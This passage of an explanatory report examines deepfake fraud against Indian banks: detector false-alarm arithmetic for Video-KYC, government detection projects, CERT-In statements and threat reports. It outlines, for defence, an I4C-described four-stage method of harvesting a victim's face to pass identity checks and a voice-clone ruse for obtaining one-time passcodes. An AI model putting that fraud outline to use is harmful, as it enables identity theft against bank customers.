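A low rate of false alarms matters most where fakes are rare, as they probably are in video-KYC, in which a bank checks a customer's identity over a video call. Video-KYC is also a plausible target. Morung Express' *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* covers an official warning about criminals who harvest facial recordings to build false identities.

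Jaju and Pitale put the number of Video-KYC calls in India at more than 1.1 million a day. If, for illustration, 1 call in 10,000 were fake, there would be about 110 fake calls a day. A detector that caught 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real calls would catch about 105 of them, but it would also flag about 11,000 real calls. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts would be correct.

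In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are fake, *d* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of real calls it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are right is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions, for 1.1 million calls a day | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 105 | 11,000 | 0.9% |
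| Detector catches only 24% of fakes | 26 | 11,000 | 0.2% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1 real call in 10,000 | 105 | 110 | 49% |
| 1 call in 100 is fake | 10,450 | 10,890 | 49% |

The second row uses Miyachi and Uys' result for videos circulating in the real world, which may not apply to live calls. The real share of fake calls is unknown and could differ greatly between banks.

A detector works better as a reason to check a customer through a second channel, such as a branch visit or a call to a number already on file, than as a replacement for that check. In the original example, if all banks used the same detector and rejected every flagged customer, they would turn away about 11,000 honest people a day. If they instead checked flagged customers again, they would have to do so for about one customer in a hundred, which may be acceptable for catching 105 impostors.

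### India's own detection tools

CERT-In was reportedly testing its own detector in October 2024. The only evidence is one unnamed source, who told Fazal at a technology conference in Mumbai that the software could detect fake audio and video and would help prosecute offenders. The source did not name the tool or give an error rate.

Three weeks later MeitY described two research projects to the Delhi High Court, which was hearing petitions about deepfakes. The court's *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024) quotes the ministry's report. One project, with a budget of about 4.8 million rupees, began in December 2021 and was due to deliver a fake-speech detector with a web interface by December 2024.

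The other project, which ended in March 2024, produced a prototype for detecting fake images and videos. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body, built it as a web portal and as an offline desktop program called FakeCheck. The web version was still in testing, and selected police agencies had received the tool to try. FakeCheck may be what CERT-In was testing, but neither account links the two.

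Such a tool is more useful to the police than to banks, because the clips the police examine are already under suspicion. If half of those clips were fake and the police used the detector in the Video-KYC example, about 99 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A court would still need to know how often the tool is wrong about the kind of recording in evidence.

By July 2026 the programme had grown. IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, told parliament that 13 deepfake detection projects had been approved. They include Saakshya, a system of several AI agents from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras, and AI Vishleshak, which is meant to improve the detection of forged audio and video. IIT Kharagpur is working on a real-time detector for fake voices, the project most relevant to the Mittal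 call.

None of these three accounts includes test results for any of the tools. Individual research teams may have published some, but no official evaluation appears to have been public by early December 2026. The most useful evidence for IIT Kharagpur's detector would be tests on phone-quality speech in Indian languages that report both the false alarm rate and the share of fakes caught.

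## What Bahl has said, and what CERT-In's reports found, in 2025 and 2026

Sanjay Bahl made at least six public appearances between April 2025 and July 2026. Coverage of these appearances does not quote him on deepfakes, though he may have discussed the subject elsewhere. His reported remarks were about AI-written phishing emails, the growing number of cyber incidents and the need to report them quickly. CERT-In's views on deepfakes in this period appear mostly in two reports it produced with the cybersecurity company SISA on threats to banks, insurers and payment companies.

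### Bahl's public remarks

MeitY launched the earlier report on 7 April 2025, according to News On AIR's *MeitY launches Digital Threat Report 2024 for banking, financial services, insurance sector* (2025). Bahl said at the launch that cybersecurity was about "securing an entire ecosystem" and that organisations had to share intelligence because threats evolve so fast. Open, the news magazine that quoted him, began its article with a deepfake of a senior employee authorising a transfer. That example reflects the report's contents, but Bahl does not mention it in the quoted remarks.

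According to The Economic Times' *Need to Use AI to Sharpen Cybersecurity*, Bahl told the newspaper's panel on AI and cybersecurity that CERT-In had about two incidents a month when it started in 2004, five or six an hour a decade ago, and four a minute now. The panel probably took place in mid-2025, because another speaker described attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Harrods as recent.

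Four a minute comes to about 2.1 million a year, close to the official 2024 total of 2.04 million reported in ThePrint's *Delhi tops cybersecurity incidents as cases double nationwide since 2021* (2026). Bahl also said that attacks had risen along with companies' reporting since the six-hour rule, so some of the growth may come from better reporting.

Sundar Balasubramanian of Check Point, a company that sells security software, gave the panel's only figure on deepfakes, saying that the cost of making a deepfake video in India had fallen to eight rupees. The Economic Times put the figure in its opening sentence and attributed it there only to "experts", so readers could easily credit it to Bahl by mistake. The article does not give the length or quality of video that eight rupees buys.

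On 7 October 2025, at the Global Fintech Festival in Mumbai, Bahl said that criminals were using AI in phishing attacks. He said reasonably attentive people could once recognise a phishing email, but now "even they are being fooled" because AI makes the attack so perfect (The Week, *AI making phishing attempts more targeted CERT-IN chief*, 2025). These remarks are the closest he came to discussing deepfakes, since a good voice clone also fools attentive people.

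Bahl gave no measurements, and he overstated the problem if he meant that nobody can identify such an email. Good grammar is no longer a sign that a message is genuine, but the recipient can still check the sender's address, see where a link leads or call the supposed sender.

In *India Can Become THE Global Leader in Cybersecurity*, an interview published on 5 December 2025, MyNation asked Bahl how CERT-In was preparing for threats from AI, quantum computing and automation. Bahl answered with a list of guidelines and white papers on subjects such as software components, satellites, drones and the security of AI systems. He did not mention deepfakes or CERT-In's November 2024 advisory about them. Most of the documents he listed are about protecting systems, not helping people judge whether a caller is real. He named banking and financial technology as the sectors at highest risk.

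In January 2026 Bahl answered questions from the public in an online session. NeGD advertised it as a chance to correct common myths and offer "simple, actionable cybersecurity resolutions" to individuals, families and businesses. The announcement does not mention deepfakes, though participants may well have asked about them.

The later threat report came out on 13 July 2026, according to Digital India's *Press Releases* (2026). At the launch, Bahl called cyber resilience a shared responsibility. He said the report called for continuous risk assessment, coordinated incident response and more information sharing, according to The Statesman's *Six of seven last year's cyber threat predictions materialised*.

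### Did nothing get through during Operation Sindoor?

Bahl also made his most contestable claim at the October 2025 festival. He said there had been "coordinated attacks" during Operation Sindoor, India's military action in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. In a story published by The Week, the news agency PTI listed attacks including misinformation, disinformation, website defacements and phishing. It paraphrased Bahl as saying that all of them had been thwarted, and quoted him as saying there was "nothing which went through", no material damage and no "cascade impacts".

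The claim makes most sense if it is about computer systems. A cascade impact is presumably a failure that spreads from one organisation to others, as when an attack on a power company shuts down hospitals. Bahl credited years of preparation, including drills, along with incident reporting within six hours and round-the-clock monitoring for unusual activity. These measures can reveal an intruder in a bank's network, but not whether people believed a false video, because the phones and servers carrying it are working normally.

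Deepfakes did reach the public during the conflict. In one, a Pakistani army spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. A clip that people have already watched and shared has not been thwarted, even if fact-checkers later expose it. Bahl's claim would therefore be wrong if he meant it to cover misinformation. He may not have, because misinformation appears in PTI's paraphrase, while his quoted words are about damage.

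"Nothing" may be too strong even for computer systems. Telangana Today (2026) reports that Lisianthus Tech, an Indian security company, put attempted attacks during the operation at nearly 1.5 million. Maharashtra's cyber police gave a similar total in May 2025 and said about 150 had succeeded. If those were mostly short-lived website defacements, Bahl could still be right that there was no material damage.

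### Deepfakes in the 2024 threat report

The statements about deepfakes in the *Digital Threat Report 2024* are the joint view of SISA, CERT-In and CSIRT-Fin (CERT-In's team for the financial sector), and should not be quoted as Bahl's. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, wrote the preface, and SISA's founder, Dharshan Shanthamurthy, wrote the introduction.

The report lists seven types of attack expected in 2025, starting with deepfakes, of which it gives two examples. In one, a finance team joins a virtual meeting, sees a deepfake video of someone it trusts and authorises a transfer. In the other, an attacker uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to reveal a password or a one-time passcode.

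The passcode example shows how a deepfake can defeat multi-factor authentication, which CERT-In recommends as a protection against deepfake fraud. Suppose a criminal has stolen a bank employee's password. To log in, the criminal also needs a code that the bank's system sends to the employee's phone. The criminal calls the employee, using a deepfake of the voice of someone in the IT department, and asks for the code. The employee reads it out, and the criminal enters it before it expires. The security system works as designed, but it accepts the login because the employee has given away the second proof of identity.

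SISA, CERT-In and CSIRT-Fin concluded that verification based on recognising a voice or a face is "no longer sufficient". This is a good reason for a company to stop approving payments based on a video call. The conclusion does not apply to calling back on a known number, which depends on who controls the number and not on how the person sounds.

The report has less evidence on how often such attacks happen. None of its eight case studies centres on a deepfake. They include inflated reward points, ransomware, an insider who misused dormant accounts and a hacked cryptocurrency wallet. The report cites an outside source for a "higher than average rise" in deepfake identity fraud in India, but gives no number.

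It recommends training staff every quarter instead of every year, including on deepfake scams. People miss many fakes even when they are looking for them, so that training would probably achieve more if staff practised refusing urgent requests and calling back, rather than listening for flaws.

SISA also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it benefits if banks believe that threats are growing. The report draws on SISA's own investigations of security breaches, and the company uses it to find customers. On its web page about the report, *The Digital Threat Report 2024 for the BFSI sector is here*, SISA invites firms to book a session to find their "blind spot". It also runs a training programme on AI security with CERT-In, which Bahl mentioned in his December interview. SISA's forecasts therefore need support from people who don't sell security services. The warning could still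 be right, and the call in Sunil Mittal's voice fits it well.

### Six predictions out of seven

In the 2025–26 report, the same organisations said that six of their seven predictions had come true. Vikaspedia's *Digital Threat Report*, an official summary, describes the six as having reached "full-scale realization". It lists observed cases, market developments and threat intelligence as the basis of the report, but does not give a scoring method, define "full-scale" or name the prediction that failed, presumably that quantum computers would threaten encryption.

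The score is less impressive because the predictions were easy to fulfil. The deepfake prediction was that attackers would increasingly use deepfakes to impersonate people and get past verification. It specified no number of cases or amount of money, so a handful of incidents might have been enough. Criminals were also likely to continue with a method that worked. The 2024 report had already listed nearly the same tactic among those observed that year, describing attackers who used AI-generated audio and video to obtain authentication codes.

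The organisations that made the predictions also judged them. An outside check against, say, the number of confirmed deepfake frauds at Indian banks in 2025 would have been much more informative. The result supports the view that deepfake fraud is a continuing problem, but it doesn't support any estimate of how common it is.

The newer report pays more attention to criminals who impersonate customers. Its forecasts, as listed in *AI-Driven Identity Attacks Emerge as Biggest Threat to India's Financial Sector* (Suryamurthy, 2026), include deepfakes of customers, synthetic identity documents and cloned executive voices used to authorise fraudulent payments. Banks may need to redesign their identity checks substantially to tell real customers from AI-generated ones.

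Such fraud is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary business. When the accountant in the earlier example sends money to a fraudster, the bank sees the right person using the right password. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) releases 2nd edition of Digital* (2026), a summary for students preparing for civil service exams, includes the finding that institutions discovered phishing, fraudulent account openings and account takeovers only after complaints or outside alerts.

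The proposed remedies suit some of these frauds better than others. Comparing a customer's identity across several databases could expose an invented person with no history, but it would help less against a deepfake of a real customer, whose records would all agree. Continuing to verify users after they log in could catch a criminal who has taken over someone's session, but it would do little for the accountant, who is the authorised user. A delay or a second approval for payments to new accounts would be more useful in that case.

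CERT-In has also issued guidelines on AI-assisted attacks. According to Outlook Money's *Banking and Healthcare Sectors Saw Over 9.7 Lakh Cyber Incidents*, they cover vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit with AI's help and ways for organisations to respond. Judging by that description, the guidelines are mainly about software flaws and have limited relevance to deepfakes.

### What the 2.9 million "attacks" were

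These warnings often come with the statistic that cyberattacks on India's financial sector rose from 1.4 million in 2021 to 2.9 million in 2025. Vision IAS gives this as a finding of the 2025–26 report, but IANS's *Indian BFSI sector faces cyberattacks at 1.6 times global average* (2026) attributes it to a May 2026 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Data Security Council of India.

The figures almost certainly cover the whole country. The government told parliament that CERT-In had recorded 1,402,809 incidents nationwide in 2021 and 2,944,248 in 2025, ThePrint reported. The 2021 total included energy, healthcare, telecoms and government as well as finance, according to ETV Bharat.

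Outlook Money reports separate figures for banking, which accounted for about a fifth of the national total in 2025:

| Banking incidents detected by CERT-In | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious scanning and probing | 470,445 | 309,288 |
| Vulnerable services | 99,663 | 39,319 |
| Total | 570,108 | 348,607 |

Scanning and probing means looking for a way into a system. A vulnerable service is a weakness, such as outdated software, that may not have been exploited. These two categories make up the entire banking total, which therefore has no separate category for deepfakes or other impersonation. Deepfake fraud could have risen or fallen sharply in 2025 without visibly changing these numbers.

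CERT-In's data cannot show how much money deepfakes cost either. In the same answer to parliament, the government said that CERT-In does not keep details of financial losses from cyber incidents.

### I4C's warning about stolen faces

The most specific official warning about deepfakes and banks in this period came from I4C, under the Home Ministry, and not from CERT-In. Its threat analysis unit issued an advisory in June 2026 about criminals who use deepfakes to defeat facial authentication and Video-KYC. The news agency IANS describes the fraud in four stages:

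1. The fraudster contacts the victim through social media, a messaging service, a job portal, a dating app or a phone call.
2. The fraudster collects recordings of the victim's face. Some may already be public. Otherwise, the fraudster gets the victim to look at the screen, turn their head, blink repeatedly or speak on camera, perhaps in a fake job interview.
3. AI software turns the recordings into a replica that imitates the victim's expressions, eye movements, gestures and perhaps voice.
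4. The fraudster uses the replica to pass identity checks, and then opens, activates or operates accounts in the victim's name.

The requests in the second stage resemble a liveness check, in which software prompts a customer to blink or turn their head to prove that they aren't a photograph. An interviewer has little reason to ask a candidate to blink repeatedly, so such a request is a useful warning sign even if the interviewer's face is real.

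I4C said it based the advisory on observed threat trends and did not mean to imply that any particular organisation had been compromised. The advisory therefore shows that officials take the method seriously, but not that criminals have often used it successfully against Indian banks.

I4C advised financial firms to build deepfake detection into the systems that sign up new customers. For individuals, it called locking one's biometric profile "the strongest defence" against this kind of identity theft. This presumably refers to Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which lets people block fingerprint, iris and face checks against their records. A lock should stop a deepfake from passing those checks, but it would probably not stop a fraudster who shows the deepfake to a bank employee on a video call and confirms the victim's identity another way, such as with a stolen passcode.

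I4C also told people to watch for alerts about unfamiliar login attempts and to report fraud on the national cybercrime portal, with the fraudster's contact details and any video links. A sudden loss of mobile service is another warning sign, because it may mean a fraudster has moved the victim's number to a new SIM card. The fraudster would then receive the victim's passcodes and would answer if the bank called the number to check.
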